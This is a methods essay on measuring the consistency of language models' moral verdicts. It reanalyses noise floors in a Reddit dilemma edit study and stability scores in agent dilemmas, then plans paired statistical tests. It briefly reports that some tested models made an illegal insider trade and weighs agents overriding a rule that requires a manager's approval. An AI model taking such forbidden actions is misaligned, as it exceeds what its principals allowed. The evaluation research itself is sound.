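Libert and colleagues ran their main study at a temperature of 0.7, which a researcher cannot repeat with Opus 4.7. Comparing Opus 4.7 with the models in that study would require running the older models again at the default temperature and collecting enough answers from each model to measure the sampling noise at that setting.

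## Everyday dilemmas from Reddit and the noise floor

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured sampling noise in their study of Reddit quarrels. They asked each model about every unedited post three times and used the disagreements to set a noise floor, the flip rate expected from chance alone. Small edits flipped verdicts slightly less often than this, so they concluded that such edits have little effect. Retelling the story from another point of view flipped verdicts about three times as often as small edits. But their noise floor appears to count disagreements differently from their flip rate, and a floor calculated the same way as the flip rate is much lower.

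### Eleven edits and a reference verdict

The posts date from January to March 2025, and each has 11 edited versions. Surface edits change something that should not matter, point-of-view edits retell the same events, and persuasion edits add or replace a sentence that argues for or against the narrator.

| Family | Edit | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | Add an irrelevant sentence | 8.1% |
| | Remove a background sentence | 7.9% |
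| | Change a trivial detail | 6.9% |
| Point of view | Retell in the third person | 27.3% |
| | Retell in the first person without Reddit's terms | 21.3% |
| Persuasion, against the narrator | Narrator admits a pattern of such behaviour | 12.1% |
| | Most people say the narrator was wrong | 11.6% |
| | Narrator expresses guilt | 10.5% |
| Persuasion, for the narrator | Narrator claims to have done nothing wrong | 11.0% |
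| | The other party always acts like this | 10.6% |
| | Everyone says the narrator was right | 9.1% |

OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B judged the posts at a temperature of 0.4. Newer models have since replaced all four. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), for example, tests Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5. The flip rates therefore describe older models, but the problem with the noise floor could arise with any model.

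The most common of the three verdicts on the unedited post served as the reference. Each model then judged each edited version once, giving about 129,000 verdicts. A verdict that differed from the reference counted as a flip. For 200 posts, van Nuenen and Sachdeva also collected 15 answers to the unedited version to measure how uncertain each model was.

Overall, 12.4% of verdicts flipped. The flip rate averaged 7.5% for surface edits, 10.8% for persuasion edits and 24.3% for point-of-view edits. The stated noise floor was 8.3%.

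### What the noise floor counts

The models differ in a way the average doesn't show. Surface edits flipped 7.3% of GPT-4.1's verdicts, nearly twice its stated floor of 3.9%. Claude's surface rate was also above its floor, at 7.1% against 6.2%. Only Qwen and DeepSeek, with floors of 9.8% and 13.4%, had surface rates below their floors.

These floors appear to be the share of posts on which a model's three verdicts were not all the same. The self-consistency figures given earlier show that GPT-4.1 gave three identical verdicts on 96.1% of posts and DeepSeek on 86.6%, which leaves exactly 3.9% and 13.4%. A flip is measured differently, by comparing one new verdict with the most common of the three.

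If a model judges Dana's story three times and answers "wrong", "wrong" and "not wrong", the story counts in full towards the noise floor. But the reference verdict is "wrong", and a fourth answer to the same prompt will probably match it, so the story may add nothing to the flip rate.

How much lower should the floor be? The following derivation is the author's own. It assumes that there are only two verdicts, that the answers are independent, and that the probability $p$ of "wrong" stays the same from run to run. The chance that three answers are not all the same is

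$$1 - p^3 - (1-p)^3 = 3p(1-p)$$

The most common of the three is "wrong" with probability $m = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$. A fourth answer to the unedited prompt then differs from it with probability

$$m(1-p) + (1-m)p = p(1-p)\,[1 + 4p(1-p)]$$

Dividing the second result by the first gives

$$\frac{\text{like-for-like floor}}{\text{stated floor}} = \frac{1 + 4p(1-p)}{3}$$

Since $4p(1-p)$ lies between 0 and 1, the like-for-like floor is between one third and two thirds of the stated floor. These limits hold for every post, so they also hold for an average over posts.

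| Model | Surface flip rate | Stated floor | Like-for-like floor | Surface flips beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 3.9% | 1.3–2.6% | 4.7 to 6.0 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 6.2% | 2.1–4.1% | 3.0 to 5.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6% | 9.8% | 3.3–6.5% | 1.1 to 4.3 points |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 13.4% | 4.5–8.9% | −0.7 to 3.7 points |
| All models | 7.5% | 8.3% | 2.8–5.5% | 2.0 to 4.7 points |

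Chance explains at most about a third of GPT-4.1's surface flips, but it could explain all of DeepSeek's. The gap between GPT-4.1's flip rate and its noise floor is too large to be the result of a small sample, since the flip rate comes from about 8,800 comparisons and the floor from 2,939 posts.

Where the noise floor falls within each range depends on how the uncertainty is spread over posts. It is near one third of the stated figure if many posts each have a small chance of an odd verdict, and near two thirds if verdicts are close to 50/50 on a few posts and settled on the rest. Two findings hint that the higher end is closer. Yagubyan's grading models were almost perfectly consistent on many tasks and close to a coin toss on others. Also, 59.0% of the Reddit posts had no surface flip in 12 comparisons (three edits and four models), compared with the 39% expected if flips were spread evenly.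 Neither finding measures the floor, but the 15 answers per post could be used to measure it directly.

The assumption of two verdicts also matters, because these models chose among five labels. If all five were equally likely, the like-for-like floor would be five sixths of the stated one. Even then, GPT-4.1's floor would rise only to 3.3%, less than half the model's surface flip rate.

*Reliability without Validity* (2026), a study of models as graders, reports how often individual runs match the majority verdict, which is closer to the measure needed here. For GPT-4.1 this was 97.3% on one test and 93.5% on another, which leaves noise of 2.7% and 6.5%. These noise figures are still slightly too low to serve as a floor, because each run counts toward the majority it is compared with. With three runs and two possible verdicts, noise measured this way would be exactly one third of the floor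 stated in the Reddit study.

Even a flip rate equal to the correct floor would not show that the edits had no effect. If $q$ is the probability of "wrong" on the edited post, the expected flip rate exceeds the floor by

$$(2m-1)(p-q)$$

When both sides are single answers, the excess flip rate equals the square of the shift in verdict probability, so it cannot be negative, but it can be when the reference is a majority verdict. Suppose the probability of "wrong" is 0.8 on two posts, and one edit raises it to 0.9 while another lowers it to 0.7. The first edit lowers the flip rate by about 8 percentage points and the second raises it by about 8, so the average is exactly at the floor although both verdict probabilities moved. DeepSeek's surface edits could have had offsetting effects like these.

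### Whether a surface edit changes the case

Verdict changes beyond the noise floor are not always inconsistencies, because a surface edit may remove something that matters. For one edit, a language model had to delete a "non-essential sentence" of background. In a post about body image, that model deleted the narrator's height, age and weight, and at least three of the four models being tested changed their verdict. A reader might well think those details matter to the quarrel.

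Lost information probably isn't the main reason verdicts flipped. Deleting a sentence flipped 7.9% of verdicts, but adding an irrelevant one flipped 8.1%. Changing a trivial detail, which removes almost nothing, still flipped 6.9%, above the top of the like-for-like range for all models together. The study's two reviewers also found unintended changes, which could affect all the surface edits. Asking the same language model to copy each post without changing anything would show how many flips come from the rewriting itself.

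### Why uncertain posts flip more often

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used the 15 repeated answers to test whether a model's uncertainty about a post predicts how often its verdict flips after an edit. They measured uncertainty as normalized entropy, which is entropy divided by its maximum, so it runs from 0 to 1 however many verdicts there are.

Using the same runs for the reference verdict and the entropy can create a false link between uncertainty and fragility. Suppose a model answers "not at fault" 14 times and "at fault" once. If the "at fault" answer is the reference, nearly every edited version of the post will seem to have flipped the verdict. That answer also raises the entropy, so one chance answer makes the post look both uncertain and fragile. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva avoided this by taking the reference verdict from run 1 and calculating the entropy from runs 2 to 15.

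The correlation between entropy and flip rate was then 0.23 for GPT-4.1 and 0.49 for DeepSeek, with the other two models in between. Using the same runs for both measures would produce higher correlations, partly because the same chance variation would affect both. But with the runs split, all 11 edits of a post are compared with one verdict, so an unusual reference verdict distorts all 11 comparisons and weakens the correlation. GPT-4.1's correlation is further limited because the model rarely changes its verdict, so its entropy varies little.

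Self-disagreement alone could produce most of this link between entropy and flip rate. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's statistical model predicted a flip rate of 15–25% at an entropy of 0.05 and 35–55% at 0.4. If entropy is measured as a fraction of its value for five equally likely labels, this report's author calculates that self-disagreement is 2–3% at 0.05 and 28–45% at 0.4. Chance therefore adds at least 25 points between the two levels, while the predicted flip rates rise by roughly 20 to 30. The rise is not evidence for van Nuenen and Sachdeva's suggestion that edits flip uncertain cases more easily than settled ones.

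Verdicts on the low-entropy posts flipped far more often than a self-disagreement rate of 2–3% would produce, so the edits changed verdicts that had looked settled. (The predicted rates are also above the overall average of 12.4%, so the 200 posts may have been more fragile than the rest.) *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) gives a general reason to expect such flips: a model's uncertainty on one prompt may not reflect its uncertainty about what the prompt means, as with Model D in the marathon example.

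Entropy is still useful for deciding which answers to distrust, but it doesn't separate noise from a systematic response to wording. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) studied models that answer questions about medical images, and calculated entropy from a single pass through the model instead of repeated answers. An item whose answer flipped under rephrasing had higher entropy than a stable item about 82% of the time. Setting aside the most uncertain fifth of the items reduced the flip rate from 12.1% to 5.7%.

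### Which way the verdicts moved

The direction of flips can show an effect that the flip rate does not. If an edit has no effect, verdicts should shift towards or away from blame no more than they do across repeated answers to the unedited post. A persuasive sentence may push verdicts mostly in one direction, and a test for directional change can detect this even when the flip rate is close to the noise floor.

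*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) uses the direction of change in this way. In one scenario, the model chooses whether to move a dog or a watercolour out of the rain first. Four models answered each paraphrase four times, and the study subtracted each model's rate of choosing the living subject on the original prompts from its rate on the paraphrases. No model showed a statistically reliable change across 262 matched prompts, though real shifts in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

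The persuasion edits to the Reddit dilemmas flipped 10.8% of verdicts, which is not far above the stated noise floor. But the direction of the flips shows a pattern that the rate alone does not. Sentences arguing against the narrator moved 1,931 verdicts towards blaming the narrator and only 601 away. Sentences meant to defend the narrator also moved more verdicts towards blame (1,404) than away from it (938).

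In one post, the narrator questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models at first blamed nobody. After one edit replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models blamed him. Across all the edits to this post, 24 of 26 flips went from clearing the narrator to blaming him. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva picked the post as an illustration, so it is not typical, but chance is unlikely to produce such a one-sided result. The result doesn't show that the models were wrong to react, since a narrator's refusal to admit fault might be relevant.

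The point-of-view edits also shifted verdicts away from blaming one side and toward blaming everyone or no one. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe the flips from surface edits as largely symmetric, which fits their view that these flips are noise.

Counts in the paper's appendix make the symmetry less certain. The appendix has no separate entry for surface edits, but subtracting the other groups from the total leaves 2,170 flips, somewhat fewer than a 7.5% rate implies. If these are the surface flips, 239 moved towards blaming the narrator and 490 moved away. The remaining flips did not change whether the narrator was to blame.

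Chance can produce a two-to-one split when flips are counted against a majority reference. If the probability of "wrong" is 0.9 on a post, the reference is nearly always "wrong", so chance flips to "not wrong" outnumber those the other way by almost four to one. Across all posts, chance flips balance only if the uncertain posts lean equally in both directions. Repeated answers to unedited posts moved 15 verdicts towards blame and 20 away, but 35 flips are too few to distinguish an even split from a two-to-one split. The direction of the surface flips therefore doesn't show whether they are noise. The point-of-view flips, unlike the surface flips, leaned towards blaming the narrator, by 1,852 to 1,254.

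### What a change of viewpoint includes

The point-of-view flip rate of 24.3% is far above any version of the noise floor, so most of those flips are systematic. Their cause is less clear. Reddit posts are already in the first person, so the first-person edit keeps the point of view but removes references to Reddit and replaces the forum's question, "Am I the asshole?", with something like "Am I at fault?" These changes alone flipped 21.3% of verdicts. The third-person retelling flipped 27.3%, only 6 points more.

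The models also received different instructions for the original posts and the retold versions. The prompt for the original posts named the forum and offered its usual abbreviations as labels. The prompts for the retold versions left out the forum's name and used labels such as "At_Fault" and "No_One_At_Fault". A model may have learned from the forum how readily its members call someone an asshole, and may apply a different standard to the word "fault". Some of the flips could therefore come from the labels instead of the narrator's voice.

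*ABHBench* (2026) isolates the viewpoint better. It casts a model as an android that must decide how to act, including whether to shoot, then rewrites the prompt in the third person while keeping the scenario, dialogue and choice labels the same. It compares the rates between the two versions with significance tests and concludes that perspective changes the models' decisions. However, the rewrite also changes the model's role from actor to observer, whereas a model judging a Reddit quarrel is an observer in both versions.

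*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), another study of Reddit posts, avoids mistaking a change in tone for a change in judgment. A model compares the answers to a first-person post and its third-person retelling, and is told to ignore a friendlier opening and check only whether both answers assign fault for the act in the same way. A strict label count also includes changes that leave the narrator's blame the same. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, these made up 42.0% of all flips caused by edits, for example from "the narrator is at fault" to "everyone is at fault".

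### Changing the instructions alone

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also changed only the instructions, using 100 unedited posts. Asking for the explanation before the verdict flipped 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the instructions to the system prompt, a separate message that sets up the model before the user's text, flipped 22.5%. They describe the moved instructions as identical, but the printed prompts differ slightly, since the system version shortens the label definitions and requires an answer in a fixed data format.

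Neither figure has a matching noise floor. The stated floor comes from the standard prompt, which asks for the verdict first. The comparable floor for two verdicts, across all models together, is at most 5.5%. That is probably a fair guide for the system prompt, which also asks for the verdict first, so most of the 22.5% is likely to be systematic. The effect ranged from 11% for Claude to 39% for GPT-4.1, which had the lowest noise floor of the four models.

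Asking for the explanation first could make verdicts vary more from run to run, so an unknown part of the 22.8% may be sampling noise from the new prompt. To measure that noise, researchers would have to give each model the same 100 posts at least twice with the explanation-first prompt.

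## Agent dilemmas with the sampling noise subtracted

Libert and colleagues collected 100 answers from each model to every prompt in their main test to measure and subtract the sampling noise. Their study, published in September 2026, tests moral action instead of moral advice. Each model plays an agent, a program that acts for someone through software tools, and the test records whether it takes one particular action. A simple text search finds the action in the answer, so no second model has to interpret free text.

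There are three scenarios. The first is the chemical leak described earlier, in which an engineer asks the agent to enter a code that would stop the leak, but the agent's instructions forbid this without a manager's approval. In the second, a technical-support agent is instructed to recommend an upgrade to customers whose plan doesn't suit them, but a confused elderly customer has already turned one down because of the cost. In the third, a prospective customer of a financial service asks what it does with personal data. The agent can answer directly, but it is instructed to prefer sending a link to the privacy policy.

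Libert and colleagues wrote the scenarios so that both options are defensible, then raised the stakes in five steps. The upgrade fee, for example, rises from a trivial amount to half the customer's monthly pension. For each step they wrote five paraphrases, full rewrites that keep the numbers and the morally relevant features the same. That makes 25 prompts per scenario, each with 100 answers sampled at a temperature of 0.7. They tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

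Only a change in the stakes can justify a different verdict, so the five paraphrases at one level of stakes are like a pair, but with five versions instead of two.

### The stability score

The stability score measures how much the verdict probability varies between paraphrases. Suppose a model takes the action in 42, 50, 55, 47 and 56 of its 100 answers to each of the five paraphrases at one level. The average rate is 0.50, and the deviations from it are −0.08, 0, 0.05, −0.03 and 0.06. Their squares add up to 0.0134. Dividing by 4, one less than the number of paraphrases, gives a variance of 0.00335.

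Some of that variance is noise. If all five paraphrases had the same true probability $p$, the observed rates would still have an average variance of $p(1-p)/100$, which is 0.0025 at $p = 0.5$. Subtracting this leaves 0.00085. With $K$ paraphrases and $n$ answers to each, the calculation is

$$\text{systematic variance} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\hat p_k - \bar p)^2 - \frac{\bar p(1-\bar p)}{n}$$

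Statisticians call this approach the method of moments. It sets an observed quantity equal to its expected value, here the systematic variance plus the noise, and solves for the systematic variance.

The last step puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1. Five observed rates vary most when two are 0 and three are 1, or the reverse, which gives a variance of 0.30. Libert and colleagues set any negative systematic variance to zero, average over the five levels, and calculate

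$$S = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{\text{average systematic variance}}{0.30}}$$

For the single level in the example, $S$ is 0.95. Without the subtraction it would be 0.89, so chance accounts for about half of the apparent shortfall from perfect stability.

Even the remaining shortfall may be due to chance. A chi-squared test divides the sum of the squared deviations, 0.0134, by the variance expected from noise, 0.0025, which gives 5.4 on 4 degrees of freedom. Five paraphrases with identical probabilities would produce a value at least that large about 25% of the time. The rates span 14 percentage points, and the average span from chance alone would be about 12.

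The score is closely related to the excess flip rate. Five paraphrases form ten pairs, and the average excess over those pairs is exactly twice the systematic variance. This average is 0.17 points in the example and 60 points at the maximum. Because the score uses a square root, small effects look bigger in the score than in the flip rate. A score of 0.9 corresponds to an excess of only 0.6 points, and a score of 0.5 to an excess of 15 points.

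As with the excess flip rate, setting negative estimates to zero brings back some of the bias. The author calculates that a model with a true probability of 0.5 on every prompt would score about 0.96 on average instead of 1. Averaging the five levels first, and setting only a negative average to zero, would raise this to about 0.98. The bias matters for telling a very stable model from a perfectly stable one, but it is tiny compared with the instability that Libert and colleagues found.

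### Differences too large for chance

They report each model's largest paraphrase spread, the gap between the highest and lowest rate among the five paraphrases at one level.

| Model | Largest spread |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 97 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 88 points |
| GLM 5.1 | 86 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 75 points |
| Llama 3.3 | 73 points |
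| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 55 points |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 46 points |

A spread of 99 points means Claude almost always took the action under one wording and almost never under another, though the stakes were the same. Eight of the nine models had a spread above 50 points on at least one scenario.

These are maximums, which exaggerate noise. Each model has 15 spreads, one for each level of each scenario, and the largest will be bigger than a typical one even if wording has no effect. But with 100 answers per prompt, a rate has a standard deviation of at most 5 points. The author calculates that if every true probability were 0.5, where noise is greatest, the largest of 15 spreads would usually be about 20 points and the largest of all 135 about 25. The chance that noise alone would produce even Mistral's 46-point spread in a given set of five paraphrases is below one in a billion. Changes in a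 provider's service between runs could add some variation, but repeated runs in the study's temperature experiment differed by only 3–10 points.

The wording did change these models' verdicts, but it is harder to tell from a maximum spread how often it did. If Claude had a 99-point spread at one level and no variation at the other four, its stability on that scenario would still be between 0.56 and 0.72, depending on where the other three paraphrases fell.

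Results also varied by scenario. Libert and colleagues combine stability with three other scores into a competence score, which is the fourth root of the product of all four. Gemini scored 0.99 on the chemical leak and 0.21 on the data question. Llama, Mistral and Qwen also scored at least 0.98 on the leak, so their stability there must have been above 0.9. Several models made the same choice on the leak at every level of harm. Three scenarios are too few to show how common either pattern is across the decisions that agents face, and Libert and colleagues present the figures as a demonstration of the method, not a ranking of models.

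More seriously, the paraphrases may not keep the case the same. A full rewrite changes thousands of small things, and one of them might make the engineer sound less certain or the customer more vulnerable. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had reviewers look for such changes in their edited posts. Libert and colleagues report no similar review, so a large spread could partly reflect justified responses to unintended changes in the story.

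Libert and colleagues also tested smaller changes separately, using the published insider-trading scenario from their temperature experiment. They varied one kind of detail at a time, such as the manager's name, the tool names or the formatting, and collected 300 answers per variant. Four of seven models sometimes made the illegal trade, and Llama's rate ranged from 0% to 88.7% across all the variants. They compared the kinds of change using Cramér's V, which rescales the chi-squared statistic to run from 0 to 1. It was 0.11 to 0.16 for names, tool names and the traded stock, 0.20 to 0.25 for formatting and the company's name, and more than 0.53 for wording and sentence structure. If each comparison had five variants, chance would produce about 0.05. A manager's name can hardly alter the ethics of insider trading, so some of the effect is clearly a fault. But the largest effects came from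 rewording, which is also the change most likely to alter the meaning by accident.

Models can change their verdicts much less often when a dilemma is simply paraphrased. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared verdicts on ten pairs of paraphrases and found that five recent models gave the same verdict on nine or ten of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched on all ten when it answered without extended reasoning. This conflicts less with Libert and colleagues' result than it seems to, because a model with a true flip rate of 26% would still match on all ten pairs about one time in twenty, and ten short pairs may not include a case as sensitive as the worst of Libert and colleagues' 15 levels.

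### What low decisiveness means

A stable model can still be unpredictable. The model in the worked example has a stability of 0.95, yet it takes the action only half the time. Libert and colleagues capture this with a decisiveness score, which at one level is

$$D = 1 - 4\bar p(1-\bar p)$$

Kwon and colleagues calculate their confidence score with the same formula. An even split, as in the example, scores 0. The published score averages over the five levels, so a model that always acts when the stakes are low and never acts when they are high counts as fully decisive, as does a model that always waits for a human.

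On the data question, six of the nine models scored below 0.20. Libert and colleagues conclude that the same prompt produced opposite verdicts roughly half the time, but this does not follow from the score, because $\bar p$ is an average over five different prompts. A model can look undecided on average while rarely changing its answer to a fixed prompt, as Model D does in the marathon example.

The stability score lets us separate sampling noise from differences between paraphrases. The pooled variance $\bar p(1-\bar p)$ is the average variance within a paraphrase plus $(K-1)/K$ times the variance between paraphrases. Libert and colleagues give Llama a decisiveness of 0.15 and a stability of 0.59 on the data question. The decisiveness score implies an average pooled variance of (1 − 0.15)/4 = 0.2125. The stability score implies a variance between paraphrases of (1 − 0.59)² × 0.30 = 0.050,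 which contributes 0.040 to the pooled variance when K = 5. This leaves 0.172 within a paraphrase, and doubling it gives the self-disagreement. The results for Llama, and for Gemini on the upgrade scenario, are as follows.

| | Llama, data question | Gemini, upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Decisiveness | 0.15 | 0.83 |
| Self-disagreement | 34% | 6% |
| Excess flip rate | 10 points | 3.5 points |
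| Flip rate between paraphrases | 45% | 9% |

Two Llama answers to the same prompt disagree about a third of the time, and two answers to different paraphrases disagree 45% of the time, so sampling noise accounts for roughly three quarters of Llama's flips. Noise also accounts for most of Gemini's flips, even though Gemini is far more decisive. These are only two of 27 combinations of model and scenario, and the share of flips due to noise must be different in the combinations with 99-point spreads.

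### Is a coin-flip verdict a moral failing?

Some people would reject the requirement that a model be decisive. Suppose two elderly customers with the same pension and the same confusion contact the same company, and the agent sells the expensive upgrade to only one of them. Libert and colleagues object that the agent treats indistinguishable cases in opposite ways. They allow that a model may be morally uncertain, but they think it should then defer to a human every time, which is a consistent policy.

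*Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) criticises systems that randomise some decisions to equalise error rates between groups, because the people who get a random decision are picked by chance and are not necessarily the ones whose cases are most uncertain.

By contrast, *Fairness Under Composition* (2018) uses a standard definition of treating like cases alike, called individual fairness. This rule allows two people's chances of an outcome to differ by no more than the people differ in ways relevant to the decision. If the two customers are alike in every relevant way, the rule requires $|p - q| = 0$. A model that sells to each with probability 0.5 passes, but one that always sells to customers in Leeds and never to those in Bristol fails, even though its decision never varies within either city.

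There is even a case for preferring the random system, because it gives everyone the same chance. *On Fairness, Diversity and Randomness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2017) describes a hypothetical classifier that always gives a benefit to one half of the men and never to the other half, while each woman gets it with probability 0.5. Half of each group benefits, but half of the men have no chance of benefiting.

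This defence works better for some verdicts than for others. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, a lottery gives each a fair chance of getting it. But a verdict on whether Dana did wrong is not a scarce good that has to be shared out. If she did wrong, everyone who is told "not wrong" gets bad advice, and it helps them little that everyone had the same chance of getting it. The customer who can't afford the upgrade is in a similar position.

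Another defence of near-even verdicts is that they reflect real moral disagreement. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) argue in *Who Gets the Kidney?* that models are too decisive. They gave nine models, most now out of date, kidney allocation choices from earlier studies with people. In one experiment, 17.3% of human answers went against the majority choice, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% for the eight models they list. People also used an option to express indecision, such as flipping a coin, which models rarely did. Dickerson and colleagues argue that a model that always makes the same choice hides disagreement among reasonable people. Russo (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, similarly treats matching the spread of human judgments as the goal. Across 1,618 real dilemmas, models came close to the human distribution only where people largely agreed.

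However, the human figures measure disagreement between people, while a model's figures measure inconsistency within one model. A sample in which 83% of people choose one patient and 17% the other could consist entirely of people who never change their minds. A model that reproduces the 83–17 split gives each user the opinion of a randomly chosen person. That is useful for predicting a survey, but someone who asks for advice sees one firm answer and cannot tell that the next person may get the opposite one. A model could instead tell every user that the question is contested, which would make its answers consistent and the uncertainty explicit.

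Whether randomness can count as legitimate uncertainty depends partly on what the model does when the reasons for uncertainty are removed. Libert and colleagues tested this with extra versions of each scenario in which everyone affected wants the same option and every authority permits it. On the data question, for example, the user supplies a legal citation that authorises disclosure. The team collected 20 answers to each of these prompts and calculated a score of twice the share of correct choices minus 1. GPT-5.4 had low decisiveness on the original data dilemma but scored the maximum of 1.0 on the clear version, as we would expect from real uncertainty. Mistral, GLM and Llama were indecisive on the dilemma and also did badly on the clear cases, which looks more like noise.

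GPT-5.4's stability on the data question was also low, so its choice depended on the wording as well as on chance. Uncertainty does not excuse the dependence on wording. Sauter and Schirmer think that some small older models, such as Llama-2-7B-Chat, chose almost at random without recognising that the cases were hard, although their near-even choices resembled human indecision.

Readers who disagree about whether random verdicts are a fault can still agree on the stability score, because a verdict probability that depends on wording violates even the equal-chance definition. They can't agree on the overall competence score, because it treats near-even verdicts as a fault. A model with a decisiveness of 0.1 and perfect scores on everything else gets 0.56 overall.

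### A stable policy with errors, or no policy

Libert and colleagues end with two possible explanations of their results. The model may have a stable moral policy but express it with errors, because training gave it competing goals or because wording distracts it. If so, developers could train it to express that policy under any wording. Alternatively, the model may have no stable policy, only a pattern of verdicts that varies with wording because it predicts the next token from the text in front of it. In that case, Libert and colleagues think that no training on the model's outputs will be enough, and safety will depend on restricting what the agent can do.

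They say that their data fit both explanations. We can write any table of verdict probabilities as an average for each level of stakes plus a deviation for each paraphrase. Someone who believes in a stable policy can then call the averages the policy and the deviations errors, however large the deviations are. Another million answers would make these numbers more precise, but would not show whether the averages reflect a policy. The rates usually moved in one direction or stayed flat as the stakes rose, and only five of the 27 combinations clearly reversed direction. But the stakes are also part of the text, so a model with no policy could respond to them as well.

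Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, claim to have found a stable core. They put 150,000 questions to each of 106 models, mapped the answers onto ten value dimensions, and compared them with about 95,000 people from the World Values Survey. The models' answers fluctuated around centres that lay close together and mostly outside the range of human national averages. This shows that the models lean in particular directions, but it is weak evidence that a policy produces the leaning, because repeated draws from any fixed distribution will scatter around a centre. Model B's verdicts, for example, also have a stable average, 88.7% "wrong", and vary around it purely by chance.

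A third possibility is that a model has several policies. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven models with published weights to choose which of two people to sacrifice in a runaway-car dilemma, for every pair from a list of 50. If a model has one ranking and adds independent noise to each person's score, its choices must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity: if it chooses A over B and B over C at least half the time, it must choose A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. The models broke this condition far more than chance allows, even with the prompt and the order of the options fixed. For instance, GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

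Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture in which each choice follows one of up to five rankings, picked at random, much like the random-preference view of human choice. On most tasks, the mixture predicted choices on unseen pairs at least as well as a single ranking did. For the car dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, compared with 2.6 for human answers. In the human data, the largest group of choices protected children and pregnant women, and a smaller one protected doctors and executives.

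Several rankings inside one model need not be rival moral outlooks, because the same method also found several rankings of American cities by population. DeepSeek placed Denver third in two of its population rankings and 41st in the main one, which shows confusion about the facts. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that errors correlated across choices could produce the same pattern, and that nobody has checked the rankings against other evidence, such as the models' reasoning. Their tests on simulated data recovered up to four rankings reliably but did worse with five, so DeepSeek's 4.9 is especially uncertain. A mixture of rankings also explains why answers to one prompt vary. It would explain a 99-point spread between paraphrases only if the wording decided which ranking the model uses, and such a model is hard to distinguish from one with no single policy.

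Settling the question would require evidence from more than one kind of response. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) takes this approach to beliefs about facts. It assumes that one hidden number for each case drives several responses, such as a stated probability and a choice of action, and tests whether the responses are still related after accounting for that number. For capable models, little relation usually remained.

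For the chemical leak, a researcher could ask a model to act, to advise a human in the same position, and to judge another agent's decision, using separate conversations and many paraphrases for each task. If one number per level of harm predicted all three responses under new wordings, that would be good evidence that the model has a stable policy but makes errors. If every paraphrase needed its own number, the model would be responding consistently to each text but would have no policy about leaks. Libert and colleagues recorded only the action, so their data can't be used for this test.

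## Planning a paired moral test

Many of the problems described so far are easier to prevent than to correct. Suppose a researcher plans a test with 200 scenarios like Dana's, each in two versions. She will collect $K$ answers to each version, all in separate conversations. She can use the same data to answer four questions, and the right value of $K$ depends on which one she is asking.

| Question | Test | Fewest answers per version |
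|---|---|---|
| Does this particular pair differ? | Fisher's exact test | 4 |
| Do the versions differ on average in one direction? | Paired test on the probability shifts, or McNemar's test for single answers | 1 |
| Do pairs differ in any direction by more than chance? | Permutation test within pairs | 2 |
| Is the difference small enough to ignore? | Equivalence test | Depends on the margin |

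A p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real difference. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The power of a test is its chance of producing a significant result when there is a real difference of a given size, and the usual target is 80%.

### Testing a single pair

Suppose the model answers "wrong" all four times for Leeds and "not wrong" all four times for Bristol. If the city has no effect, the four "wrong" answers were equally likely to be any four of the eight. There are 70 ways to choose four answers from eight, and only two of them put every "wrong" answer in the same city, so Fisher's exact test gives p = 2/70 = 0.029. With three answers per version there are only 20 ways, so even a complete reversal gives p = 2/20 = 0.10, and no single pair can be significant at the 0.05 level.

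Four answers are enough only if the reversal is complete. In the earlier example, "wrong" appeared in nine of ten answers for Leeds and six of ten for Bristol, which gives p = 0.30. For true probabilities $p$ and $q$, the number of answers per version that gives 80% power is roughly

$$K \approx 7.85 \times \frac{p(1-p) + q(1-q)}{(p-q)^2}$$

The constant 7.85 combines the 5% significance level with the 80% power. Telling 0.8 from 0.6 takes about 80 answers per version, or about 90 with Fisher's test, which is slightly stricter than the approximation. Telling 0.8 from 0.7 takes about 290 answers per version. Even at 80 answers per version, testing all 200 pairs would take 32,000 answers.

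Testing many pairs also produces false alarms. If the city never matters, 200 tests at the 0.05 level will flag up to ten pairs on average. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which makes the threshold 0.00025 for 200 pairs and 0.00005 for 1,000. A complete reversal with eight answers per version has a p-value of 0.00016, which is low enough for 200 pairs but not for 1,000. A study of 1,000 pairs needs at least nine answers per version, which lowers the smallest possible p-value to 0.00004.

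Bonferroni's method limits the chance of even one false alarm. A researcher who can tolerate a few can control the false discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of false alarms among the flagged pairs. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m} \times 0.05$$

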